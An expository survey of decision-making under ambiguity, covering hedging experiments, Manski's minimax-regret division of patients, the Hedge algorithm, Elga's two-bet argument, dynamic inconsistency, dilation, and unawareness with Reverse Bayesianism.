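Dominiak and Schnedler (2011), in *Attitudes toward uncertainty and randomization*, found that most ambiguity-averse people are neutral about letting a coin choose between uncertain bets. If they disliked ambiguity for the reason the axiom suggests, they should prefer the coin. The working-paper version, *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (2009), gives results for 88 people. Each person valued several tickets, including one for yellow and one for white from an urn of unknown composition, and one whose colour depended on a coin. Of the 48 ambiguity-averse people, 10 valued the coin ticket above both of the others, 24 valued it between the two or equal to one of them, and 14 valued it below both.

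The choices of those 14 people are hard to explain with any standard theory. They may have disliked the more complicated ticket or leaving the choice to a coin. The stakes were also small, since a winning ticket paid 10 cents, though each person could collect up to 160 tickets.

In *Hedging and Ambiguity* (2016), Oechssler, Rau and Roomets made the hedge more obvious by asking 178 people to name one colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and one to bet on if it landed tails. Anyone who named two different colours had an even chance of winning €5, whatever the urn contained. The experimenters carried out the bet, so participants didn't have to hold themselves to their plan after the toss. Only about a third hedged, fewer than the half expected if people had ticked boxes at random. Changing the order of the decision, the toss and the draw made no significant difference.

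The experimenters did not measure anyone's attitude to ambiguity, so many of those who passed up the hedge may not have cared about ambiguity. Oechssler and Roomets later offered 124 students a choice between hedges that paid $21 or $22 (depending on the group), bets on the coin that paid $20, and bets on one colour. The hedges and the coin bets both won half the time, but over a third of the students chose a coin bet even though it paid less. Students who showed ambiguity aversion in a separate hypothetical question were more likely to choose a coin bet.

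One explanation is that people don't notice that the hedge removes the ambiguity. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this by showing some players two short videos before a single bet for $10. One video grouped the possibilities by the ball and showed that betting by coin toss wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. The other grouped them by the coin and showed that the chance of winning is unknown whether it lands heads or tails. Some players could choose a bet that a real coin toss would settle, while others could only imagine tossing a coin.

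| | Bet on white | Bet on green or yellow | Let the coin decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin option, no videos | 45% | 55% | – |
| No coin option, both videos | 58% | 42% | – |
| Coin option, no videos | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Coin option, both videos | 23% | 21% | 55% |

The videos gave no new information about the urns or prizes, so they must have changed how people understood the problem. When the coin was available, twice as many people took it after watching both. A group that saw only the first video took it 67% of the time, compared with 41% for a group that saw only the second. When the coin wasn't available, people placed more bets on white after the videos, which suggests that an imaginary coin is a poor substitute for a real one.

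Each group had only about 45 to 60 people, and the fall in white bets from 37% to 23% was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Kuzmics and colleagues had also already looked at the data when they decided to compare the two groups that saw both videos. Even so, these results make it risky to treat a first choice as a settled preference.

There is also evidence that some people hedge without being prompted. Experimenters often ask for several choices and then pay for one at random, which has the same effect as Raiffa's coin. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) paid slightly more for winning bets on a bag of unknown composition than for winning bets on a known one. When people made only one choice, about half gave up the extra money to avoid the unknown bag. When they chose a bag for each colour and a die decided which choice counted, 25% to 29%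 avoided it both times. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people considered their choices together.

So the axiom poorly describes what most people do unprompted. It works better as a standard to follow after thinking the problem through, although 23% of the players still preferred a 49% chance to a 50% one after hearing both sides.

### Dividing the clinic's patients

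A player who flips a coin to choose between bets turns ambiguity into risk but still ends up with one bet, whereas a clinic with many patients can divide them among treatments. The economist Charles Manski has argued since the early 2000s that governments and health agencies should divide people among options more often. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) shows how minimax regret determines the share assigned to each option.

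Suppose the clinic gives the new treatment to a share d of its patients. If the new treatment cures 20%, each patient on it loses 0.3 compared with the old one, so the clinic's regret is 0.3d. If the new treatment cures 90%, each patient still on the old one loses 0.4, so the regret is 0.4(1 − d). Raising d increases the first regret and reduces the second. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

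0.3d = 0.4(1 − d), which gives d = 4/7.

The clinic should put about 57% of its patients on the new treatment. Its largest regret is then about 0.17, compared with 0.3 if everyone gets the new treatment and 0.4 if everyone gets the old one. In general, if the old treatment is worth A and the new one is worth somewhere between L and U, with A inside that range, the share on the new treatment is

d = (U − A)/(U − L).

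For example, if a pilot study raised the new treatment's minimum cure rate to 45%, the share would rise to 8/9.

Maxmin recommends giving every patient the old treatment, which cures 50% of patients in every state. Giving some patients the new treatment can only lower the guaranteed cure rate, which is about 33% under Manski's division. Splitting patients between the treatments hedges only against regret, because the clinic would regret using the old treatment if the new one works well and regret using the new one if it doesn't. This argument for splitting therefore applies only if the clinic cares about missed opportunities.

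In Manski's most dramatic example, a disease he calls x-pox infects a whole community and kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half the community is sure to survive. Maxmin and minimax regret both recommend the even split, but Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course.

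A planner who has a single probability for each treatment's success and cares only about the expected number of cures would usually give everyone the treatment with the higher probability. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) notes that Manski's rule still divides patients when the planner knows the exact range that the available kind of evidence leaves open, so the split isn't just a response to small samples.

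### Changing the shares over time

Dividing patients also produces evidence about both treatments. If x-pox arrived in two waves, splitting the first wave between the treatments would show which one works, and everyone in the second wave could be saved. Manski's "adaptive diversification" applies the same formula to each new group of people, using the range still possible when that group arrives.

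He illustrates this with a school district that is considering a summer programme for children about to start high school. Without the programme, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The district therefore gives the programme to (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of the first group.

A year later, 90% of these students have completed their first grade. If no student ever completed another, the average would be 0.9 grades. If every student completed every remaining grade, it would be 3.9. The district uses this narrower range for the next group and updates it as more results arrive.

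| Time since the first group started | Possible average with the programme | Share of the new group that gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 year | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 years | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 years | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 years | 3.1 | 100% |

If the final average had been below 2.7, the share would have ended at zero. Each group gets the division that minimises its own largest regret, so the district never sacrifices one group's interests to benefit a later group.

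Manski contrasts this with drug trials, which typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people even if millions might benefit. The regulator then keeps the old treatment unless a statistical test gives strong evidence against it. He objects that these tests weight the two possible mistakes unequally and don't account for how much harm each would do.

But an agency doesn't always need to assign a large share of people to a new option to learn whether it works better. A few dozen patients would be enough to tell a 20% cure rate from a 90% one. If the clinic gets results within weeks, running a small trial and then giving everyone the better treatment is likely to do less harm than putting 57% of patients on the new treatment at once. The argument for large shares is stronger when results take years and each new group needs a decision in the meantime, as in the school district.

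Another objection is that two patients who look the same to the doctor may get different treatments, and one may die as a result. Manski replies that they are treated equally in one sense, because each has the same chance of getting either treatment. He admits that democratic societies usually want more than this. For example, they expect people with the same income and deductions to owe the same tax, and would not be satisfied with a lottery over tax rates. But they also accept random tax audits and random calls for jury service, and the United States used a draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Medical ethics also permits randomised trials when nobody knows which treatment is better.

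These examples show that unequal results are sometimes acceptable, though none of the lotteries outside medicine was designed to deal with ambiguity. Trials are a closer comparison, but their volunteers consent to take part. The clinic can spread its risk over many people, whereas each patient gets only one treatment. A patient who wants the old treatment because its record is known might reasonably object to a policy that gives her a 57% chance of the other one.

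### The Hedge algorithm

When a choice repeats many times, an agent can adjust her shares after every result. The computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published a method for doing this in 1997, called Hedge. The agent has N "experts", which could be forecasters, investment funds or fixed courses of action. In each round, every expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. She has no probabilities for these losses, and an opponent who knows her method may even choose them. She proceeds as follows:

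1. She gives every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, she divides her stake among the experts in proportion to their weights.
3. She sees every expert's loss, and her own loss is the average of these, weighted by her shares.
4. She multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive number she fixed at the start, and begins the next round.

Suppose there are two experts with equal shares and η is about 0.69, so that a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. If the first expert loses 1 and the second loses nothing, the agent loses 0.5, and the shares for the next round are 1/3 and 2/3. If the same thing happens again, she loses 1/3 and the shares become 1/5 and 4/5. An expert that keeps losing soon has almost no influence, but its share never reaches zero, so it can regain influence if the others start to do worse.

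The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. If she knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets η = √(8 ln N / T), her regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. It comes from later work that somewhat tightened Freund and Schapire's original bound.

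The proof follows the total of all the weights. The total starts at N, and can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which after T rounds is exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. In each round, the total shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−η × the agent's loss + η²/8), by a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. If the agent's total loss is L, then

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N × exp(−ηL + Tη²/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

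A small η makes the first term on the right large, because the agent reacts too slowly to bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because she reacts too strongly to single rounds. The recommended value makes the two terms equal and gives the bound. The bound holds even if the losses follow no stable pattern.

The bound limits only how much more the agent loses than the best single expert, so she can still do badly. If the best of the 10 experts loses 6,000 over the 10,000 rounds, she may lose up to 6,107. She may also lose much more than someone who switches experts at the right moments. If one expert loses 1 in every odd round and another loses 1 in every even round, each loses 5,000, but a person who followed the first in even rounds and the second in odd rounds would lose nothing.

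The guarantee also covers only the total over many rounds, so it offers little protection to an agent whom one bad round could ruin. For a single choice between two experts, the bound on her regret is about 0.59, while an even split already keeps it to 0.5 or less.

She also has to see what every expert would have lost. A clinic that divides a large group between two treatments can learn this by observing both results, but a doctor with one patient sees only the result of the treatment she chose, so she needs a different method with a weaker guarantee.

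If the agent can't divide her stake, she can use the shares as probabilities and pick one expert at random. The bound then applies to her expected loss, if whoever sets the losses can't see which expert she picked. Similarly, Raiffa's coin toss works as a hedge only if nobody can see the result before filling the urn.

### Where hedging fails

Some choices have consequences that everyone shares, as in Manski's example of carbon emissions. Governments can set different rules for different firms and households, but they can't confine each rule's effects on the climate to the people who follow it. A government can still choose a policy by tossing a coin, but this hedges only the expected result, and everyone then lives with the policy chosen.

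The same difference arises if the clinic tosses one weighted coin for everyone. With a 4/7 chance of choosing the new treatment, the expected cure rate in the bad case is about 33%, as it is under Manski's division, but the actual rate will be either 50% or 20%. This matters if the clinic is trying to avoid a disaster, but not if it cares only about expected cures.

Hedging also needs options that fail in different circumstances. Suppose two new drugs act on the same protein. Each yields 1 if the protein plays a part in the disease and 0 if it doesn't, and so does any mixture of the two. If the probability that the protein plays a part is between 0.3 and 0.7, the mixture's lower expectation is still 0.3, the same as for either drug alone. An agent may not know whether her options fail together, and past results can be misleading. For example, a bank that lends in many towns may see loans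 fail separately for years only because no national slump has happened yet.

Some hedges are not best under any probability distribution. Suppose running two treatments side by side reduces cures by 0.01 per patient. A split would otherwise tie for best when the new treatment's average cure rate is exactly 50%, but this loss makes some undivided plan better whatever that rate is. E-admissibility therefore excludes the split, as does maximising expected cures, but the split's largest regret is only about 0.18.

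A Bayesian would say that the clinic gains nothing by dividing its patients, because whatever it believes, some undivided plan is better. A defender of minimax regret can reply that which plan is better depends on the belief, and the clinic has no grounds for choosing one belief over another. The Bayesian's argument is stronger if the clinic cares only about expected cures. But the clinic may think a very low overall cure rate would be especially bad, in which case the payoffs in the table were wrong.

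Suppose the clinic scores an overall cure rate by its square root. If it gives equal weight to cure rates of 20% and 90% for the new treatment, and running two treatments costs nothing extra, its best plan is to put 5/12 of its patients on the new one. This scores about 0.714, more than either treatment alone. A clinic with these values should divide its patients even if it is sure of the probabilities.

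## Sequences of choices and new information

Most of the rules so far cover a single choice, but people usually make many choices in a row and learn things between them. An agent who follows a reasonable rule every time can still end up with less than she could have had for certain, or abandon a careful plan as soon as she learns something new. Some philosophers think these problems show that a rational agent needs a single probability for each event.

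### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) describes two bets on a claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

The agent decides on A and, immediately afterwards, on B. She knows from the start that both offers are coming, she learns nothing about H in between, and she cares only about money. Elga's argument has four steps:

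1. A perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets, because refusing both leaves her 5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true.
2. If she could rationally have a credal set for H, there would have to be an acceptable rule connecting the set to her choices.
3. There is no such rule. Some rules permit her to refuse both bets, some price every bet as exactly as a single probability would, and the rest make her beliefs or choices depend on something irrelevant.
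4. So a perfectly rational agent has a single probability for H.

An agent with a single probability p meets the first condition automatically. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, so she accepts it if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, so she accepts it if p is above 40%. Whatever the value of p, she accepts at least one of the bets. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different probabilities for H, as long as each has a precise one.

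Now suppose the agent's credal set includes every probability of H from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. Refusing a bet is worth 0, so maximality permits her to refuse A and then refuse B. Isaac Levi had already accepted this consequence for his own theory, because he saw no obligation to rely on the same distribution in two separate choices. Elga finds this consequence absurd, but admits that he has no further argument for his first step.

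A stricter rule could require her to bet as if the chance of H were 45%, the midpoint of her range. She would then accept both bets. But she would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if her evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it can't justify an exact price either.

### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Under maxmin expected utility, an agent who knows about B when she decides on A should accept both bets. If she accepts A, adding B will give her a sure 5, while stopping there has a lower expectation of −5, so she will accept B too. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its lower expectation is −7.5, and she will end up with 0. Elga originally thought that this rule also permits refusing both bets. It does if the agent considers each bet in isolation, since both have negative lower expectations.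 Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and he conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this works for any credal set, provided the agent is sure she will remember her first choice, keep the same beliefs about H, and follow the rule again. If the lowest probability of H in her set is above 40%, she will accept B even if she has refused A. If that probability is 40% or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0, while accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5.

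Looking ahead helps less under the more permissive rules. Chandler shows that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility still allow the agent to refuse both bets. These rules may permit either choice about B, so she can't use them to predict whether she will accept it. If she thinks her choice about A won't affect how likely she is to accept B, then B makes no difference to that first choice, and refusing A is still permissible.

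She could instead choose between four whole plans: accept A only, B only, both or neither. Accepting neither is worse than accepting both under every distribution, so maximality excludes it and permits the other three. If she picks "B only", she refuses A and then has to accept B.

Elga objects with the example of Sally, who has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. He compares her with a Sally who was never offered A. B pays the same in both cases, and Sally has the same beliefs about the weather and cares only about money, so he thinks the same choices must be rationally permissible in both. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to a theory that permits refusing either bet but not both.

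He also considers the idea that refusing A narrows her range for H to between 60% and 80%, so she then accepts B. On this view, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become confident that it would rain, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

The objection to narrowing is convincing, but the objection to plans is weaker. Sally has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so keeping to her plan doesn't require her to do anything she considers worse. The plan settles a choice that her beliefs leave open. Elga can reply that once Sally has refused A, she can no longer get the sure 5, so she no longer has that reason to accept B. This shows that she could break the plan without making a further mistake, but not that anything is wrong with adopting and keeping such plans.

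The remaining option is to accept that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that a parallel argument would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong a conclusion. Their position is easiest to accept if the agent doesn't expect bet B. If she knows about both bets in advance, it is hard to see what she gains by giving up 5.

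The argument therefore mainly affects agents who abstain from each bet separately. It doesn't count against hedging, since accepting both bets is a hedge. It can also affect precise Bayesians if their probabilities change. Someone who puts H at 70% when she considers A and at 30% when she considers B will refuse both. Elga's example rules out such a change, but an agent whose probability is only a guess may struggle to keep it fixed for months. If a manager with a probability of 70% decided on A and another with a probability of 30% decided on B, they would cost their firm the same 5, even though Elga allows that both managers might be rational.

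### Money pumps and inertia

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with what she had at the start minus some money. This may seem more serious than missing a sure gain. Suppose a walker owns a light umbrella, which he prefers to a heavy one, but can't compare either umbrella with a raincoat. A trader offers to swap his light umbrella for the raincoat, and later the raincoat for the heavy umbrella. If he agrees to both swaps, he ends up with the heavy umbrella, and he might then pay to get the light one back.

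Bewley answers that inertia blocks the money pump. A walker with inertia accepts a trade only if it increases the expected value of what he has under every distribution in his credal set, so no series of trades can bring him back to where he started with less money. He doesn't prefer the raincoat to the light umbrella, so he refuses the first swap.

Inertia is worse at securing gains. If Elga's agent starts with no bets and considers each one as it arrives, she refuses A and then B. But accepting both is better than her status quo under every distribution, so Bewley's rule requires her to accept them if she considers them as a package. She misses the gain of 5 only if she fails to look ahead or doesn't know that the second bet is coming.

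### A plan that the agent later rejects

Learning something between choices can cause a different problem, even for an agent who ranks every option. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she receives 6. If not, she picks red or blue and receives 6 if she is right. She can plan to pick red, which amounts to a bet on red or yellow, or blue, which amounts to a bet on blue or yellow.

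Under maxmin expected utility, she plans to pick blue. She then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in her credal set. If b was the chance of blue, the chance of red is now

(1/3) / (1/3 + b).

This is 1 if the urn holds no blue balls and 1/3 if it holds 60 of them.

| | Expected value before the news | Expected value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick red | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
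| Pick blue | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The lower expectation is now 2 for red and 0 for blue, so she picks red. All she has learned is that the ball is not yellow, which is the only case in which the two plans differed.

Her original plan was a hedge. A shortage of blue balls would have meant more yellow ones, so a bet on both colours was safe. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, she has only a bet on blue. A player who tosses a coin to choose between two ambiguous bets also loses the hedge on seeing the coin land, so new information of this kind is mainly a problem for hedging.

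The same conflict can arise for anyone who makes the common choices in Ellsberg's problem, whether or not she uses the maxmin rule. She would plan to pick red if yellow paid 0, but blue if yellow paid 6. Once she hears "not yellow", the remaining possible outcomes are the same in both versions. If she considers only those outcomes, she will make the same choice in both and so break one of her plans. An agent with a single probability avoids this because the payoff for yellow adds the same amount to both options.

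Agents who use Bewley's rule or maximality don't reverse a strict preference in this way either. Suppose that, after the news, another way of continuing a plan were better under every updated distribution. Including it from the start would then have made the whole plan better under every original distribution, assuming each gave the news a positive probability. In the urn example, such an agent has no preference between red and blue before or after the news.

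### What the repairs cost

The maxmin agent could commit herself to picking blue, perhaps by leaving instructions with someone else, and so keep the guaranteed expected value of 4. If she cannot bind herself, she has to pick blue to keep that value, even though she would rather pick red. This is harder to defend than Sally's plan, which never went against her preferences. Defenders of "resolute choice", such as the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, think sticking to the plan can still be rational, because people who keep to their plans do better in some situations than people who don't.

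If she instead foresees her own reversal, she expects to pick red and values the whole arrangement at 2. She would value a bet on blue or yellow at 4 if it were settled without her hearing anything first. She would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid relevant news, whereas foresight gained her 5 in Elga's example.

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a restriction on credal sets that prevents the reversal. The set has to include every combination of a possible probability for the news and a possible probability for what follows it. In the urn, the chance of yellow could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red after "not yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. The overall chance of red then ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, when yellow has a 2/3 chance and red has a 1/3 chance after "not yellow", to 1, when yellow has no chance and red is certain after "not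 yellow".

With this larger set, the plan to pick red has a lower expectation of 2, and the plan to pick blue has a lower expectation of 0. She plans to pick red and doesn't change her mind. But her set now includes every probability of red from 1/9 to 1, even though she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. She also no longer prefers a bet on blue or yellow to one on red or yellow, so the repair removes part of the behaviour that maxmin expected utility was supposed to accommodate.

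The restriction also depends on what she expects to learn. If she were going to learn whether the ball was red, her original set would already satisfy the restriction. Her evidence about the urn is the same in both cases, so the larger set is hard to interpret as a record of what that evidence leaves open.

### News that widens a range

New evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise, which is called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Roger White. Someone who knows whether a claim X is true paints over a fair coin so that nobody can see which side is heads. She then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. An agent who knows nothing about X sees the coin land with "X" facing up.

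Before she looked, the agent gave heads a probability of 1/2. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false. If x is a possible probability for X, then:

- The chance of heads with "X" facing up was x/2.
- The chance of tails with "X" facing up was (1 − x)/2.

These add up to 1/2, so the chance of heads, given that "X" is facing up, is x. Her set includes every value of x from 0 to 1, so heads could now have any probability. If the coin had landed with "not X" facing up, the chance of heads would be 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

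White thinks this is wrong because seeing a claim she knows nothing about seems irrelevant to how the coin landed. He adds that if she knows her probability for heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever she sees, it should already have that range.

The first point is doubtful. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads when she sees "X", and seeing it is irrelevant only if she is exactly 50% sure of X. The reply to the second point is that the two outcomes leave her with the same range of probabilities for heads but different beliefs. The distribution on which X is 90% likely gives heads a 90% chance if "X" is facing up and a 10% chance if "not X" is, and these average to 1/2. A group of precise Bayesians who disagreed about X would come to disagree about heads in the same way, without any of them making a mistake.

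So dilation seems acceptable as a change in belief, but it can lead to odd choices. Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the coin landed heads and loses 2 if it landed tails. Before looking, she values it at 0.5. After looking, its expected value could be anything from −2 to 3, so under maxmin expected utility she refuses it whichever side she sees. She would therefore pay up to 0.5 to avoid looking at the coin before she bets.

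The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, for a precise Bayesian, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. She can always ignore it, and she changes her choice only when the new probabilities favour another option. If she is 90% sure of X, for example, the bet is worth 2.5 when she sees "X" and −1.5 when she sees "not X". She takes it only in the first case, so looking raises the expected value of her decision from 0.5 to 1.25.

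A Bayesian with precise probabilities may still refuse information if she expects to overreact to it. It is stranger that a maxmin agent may refuse information even though she expects to respond to it exactly as her rule requires.

Under maximality, she can plan to take the bet whichever side she sees, because nothing she learns will make refusing it better under every distribution. Under inertia, she can also keep this plan if it counts as her status quo. If her status quo is not betting, however, she will refuse the bet after looking and lose the 0.5. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s article reports that Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that Good's result partly survives for imprecise probabilities. The puzzle is therefore most serious for agents who abstain because of the worst case.

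### Simulated betting

A wide credal set can also make an agent slow to learn. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks the chance that it favours heads is between 10% and 90%. After one toss lands heads, her range narrows to between 50% and about 99%. But if her range had started at 0% to 100%, it would stay there after any number of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia, which is unrelated to Bewley's inertia. One common response is that an agent should never start with the full range.

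Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, used simulated players to measure how much players lose by learning slowly. In each game, the players watched four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then could bet on the fifth or abstain and receive 0. At a randomly chosen price d between 0 and 1, a bet on heads won 1 − d or lost d, and a bet on tails won d or lost 1 − d. Players kept what they had learned for the next game. Each test lasted 1,000 games, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for each of five coins, whose chances of heads were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

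The standard Bayesian player started with a flat prior, which treats every bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the player's probability for heads was (k + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise players instead had a range of probabilities, from (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100), which is 1% to 99% before any tosses. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the standard player put the chance of heads at about 93%, while the imprecise players' range still ran from 20% to 98.4%.

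The imprecise players updated the same way but used different decision rules. The table shows how often some of them abstained when the coin was fair.

| Player | Average number of games without a bet, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian | 0 |
| Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 3/4 on the best case | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 26 |
| Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 1/4 on the best case | 39 |
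| A rule adapted from Ellsberg's | 58 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 77 |

The standard player's profit was the benchmark. Among the imprecise players, the optimistic Hurwicz player did best and the maxmin player did worst. A player who used interval dominance, and chose at random when the rule left several options, earned about as little as the maxmin player. This player also had a net loss far more often than any other, because some of the random choices were bets on the wrong side. The maxmin player was not protected from net losses by being cautious either, since players needed profits from good bets to offset the inevitable bad ones. An earlier study, *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), also found that imprecise players did worse in the short run.

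The losses from abstaining were probably small overall. A bettor who knew the coin was fair could expect to earn about 250 over the 1,000 games. The width of the maxmin player's range implies that abstaining reduces this by about 5, or 2%. Most of that loss comes early, since by the same calculation the player sits out about 13 of the first 20 games. The loss therefore matters more to someone with only 20 decisions to make.

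The design also favours players who learn quickly. The tosses were independent, the bias never changed, and all the players knew this, so every toss was useful evidence. No single bet could ruin anyone, so caution had little benefit. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases like Keynes's European war, where nobody has a series of similar events to learn from. The result also depends on the width of the imprecise players' starting range, because a narrower range would have let them learn faster.

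Radzvilas and colleagues also stress that the standard player did well because of its flat prior, and that Bayesian theory permits many worse priors. Suppose a precise Bayesian starts at the top of the imprecise players' range, with a 99% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 10% of the time. After 2 heads in 25 tosses, she still puts the chance of heads at about 81% and will pay up to 0.81 for a bet worth 0.1. The maxmin player would not bet at any price between 0.03 and 0.8.

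## Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every rule so far starts from a table whose columns are supposed to cover everything that might happen. The agent need not know how probable each column is, but she has to know what the columns are. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She lists a state in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't, but never thinks of a third, in which it eats native plants instead. The example is based on an episode in Australia in the 1920s that ended well, though other imported pest controls there did not. Failing to think of a possible state is called unawareness, whether the agent lacks the necessary concepts or has overlooked something.

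### What breaks when a column is missing

The clinic's new treatment might have a side effect that nobody has imagined, which would lower its payoff to −1 per patient. Or the old treatment might have the hidden harm, and the new one's payoff would be 0.5 in that state. The table shows what the clinic would choose if it added a column for either possibility.

| Rule | Original table | New treatment has a hidden harm | Old treatment has a hidden harm |
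|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Old | Old | New |
| Hurwicz, with α = 3/8 | Old | Old | New |
| Minimax regret | New | Old | New |

Adding a single missing column to the table can reverse what any of these rules recommends, and cautious rules offer no special protection. Maximin guards against the worst listed outcome, but an unlisted one may be worse. Regret may also be understated, because the clinic measures it against the best treatment it knows about, and there may be a better one.

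Widening the credal set doesn't help either, since even the widest set covers only the listed states.

Hedges can fail in the same way. Raiffa's coin guarantees an even chance of winning only if every ball in the second urn is green or yellow. If 20 of the 100 balls are blue, betting by coin toss wins 40% of the time, less than the 49% from betting on white.

### Adding "something else"

An obvious fix is to add a "something else" column, which philosophers call a catch-all. The agent might estimate its probability from how often similar lists have proved incomplete, but its payoffs are harder to estimate.

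Suppose the clinic now expects the new treatment to cure 60% of patients and the old one 50%, but gives "something else" a probability of 5%. If the new and old treatments are worth u and v in that column, their expected values are 0.57 + 0.05u and 0.475 + 0.05v. The new treatment is therefore better unless v is more than 1.9 above u. The clinic has to judge this difference without being able to describe the outcomes. If it gives both treatments the same value there, the column has no effect on the comparison. Under maximin, an equally terrible value for both would leave them tied and give the clinic no guidance.

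The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) give conditions under which an agent's choices reveal both the probability she assigns to discovering unknown consequences and the utility she assigns to consequences she can't imagine, which may not exist. She can then calculate an expected utility, but the utility she assigns to the unknown reflects her attitude towards it and isn't evidence of what the unknown consequences are or whether they exist.

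Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering everything else makes sense to the agent. To understand "all the other ways the world might be", she would need some grasp of the complete list, which she lacks. They accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever she suspects she has left out, and that seems enough for practical purposes. The catch-all column matters when she has some reason to think one option is more exposed to surprises than another, for instance because one treatment has been in use for fifty years and the other for six months.

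A decision-maker can also do without the list of states. *Empirical Decision Theory* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a record of which actions led to which consequences. In its example, an employee can clock out with any of five coloured cards, and each time a machine pays some amount onto his canteen card by a mechanism he doesn't know. After a month of trying the cards, he can compare their results without listing the machine's possible settings. But the statistical guarantees require each card's results to keep coming from the same process, or nearly the same one. If the red card paid well all month but was going to wipe out his balance next Tuesday, he could not tell that from his record.

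### Keeping the old ratios

Once someone discovers a new possibility, she has to fit it into her existing beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't do this, because it only removes states and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for going the other way. (The journal version appeared in 2013.)

They define a state by the outcome each action would have. With two treatments and two outcomes, cured and not cured, there are 2² = 4 states. If doctors discover a third outcome, such as liver damage, there are 3² = 9. If they discover a third treatment instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each of the original four splits in two.

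Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same when someone learns of a new outcome. Suppose a doctor thinks a new treatment has a 60% chance of curing a patient and a 40% chance of failing. She should then value a ticket that pays 2 for a cure as highly as one that pays 3 for a failure, since both are worth 1.2. She then learns that the treatment might instead cause liver damage, and neither ticket pays anything if it does. Karni and Vierø assume that learning of new possibilities doesn't change her preference between two options that give the same result in all of them. She should therefore still value the tickets equally, which is possible only if the probabilities of cure and failure remain in the ratio 3 to 2.

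Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new outcome should get. If the doctor gives liver damage 10%, cure and failure fall to 54% and 36%. If she gives it 1%, they fall to 59.4% and 39.6%. Suppose liver damage has a utility of −2, and the old treatment cures 50% of patients and never causes it. The old treatment is then worth 0.5, and the new one is worth 0.34 in the first case and 0.574 in the second. She should choose the new treatment only if she gives liver damage a probability below about 4%.

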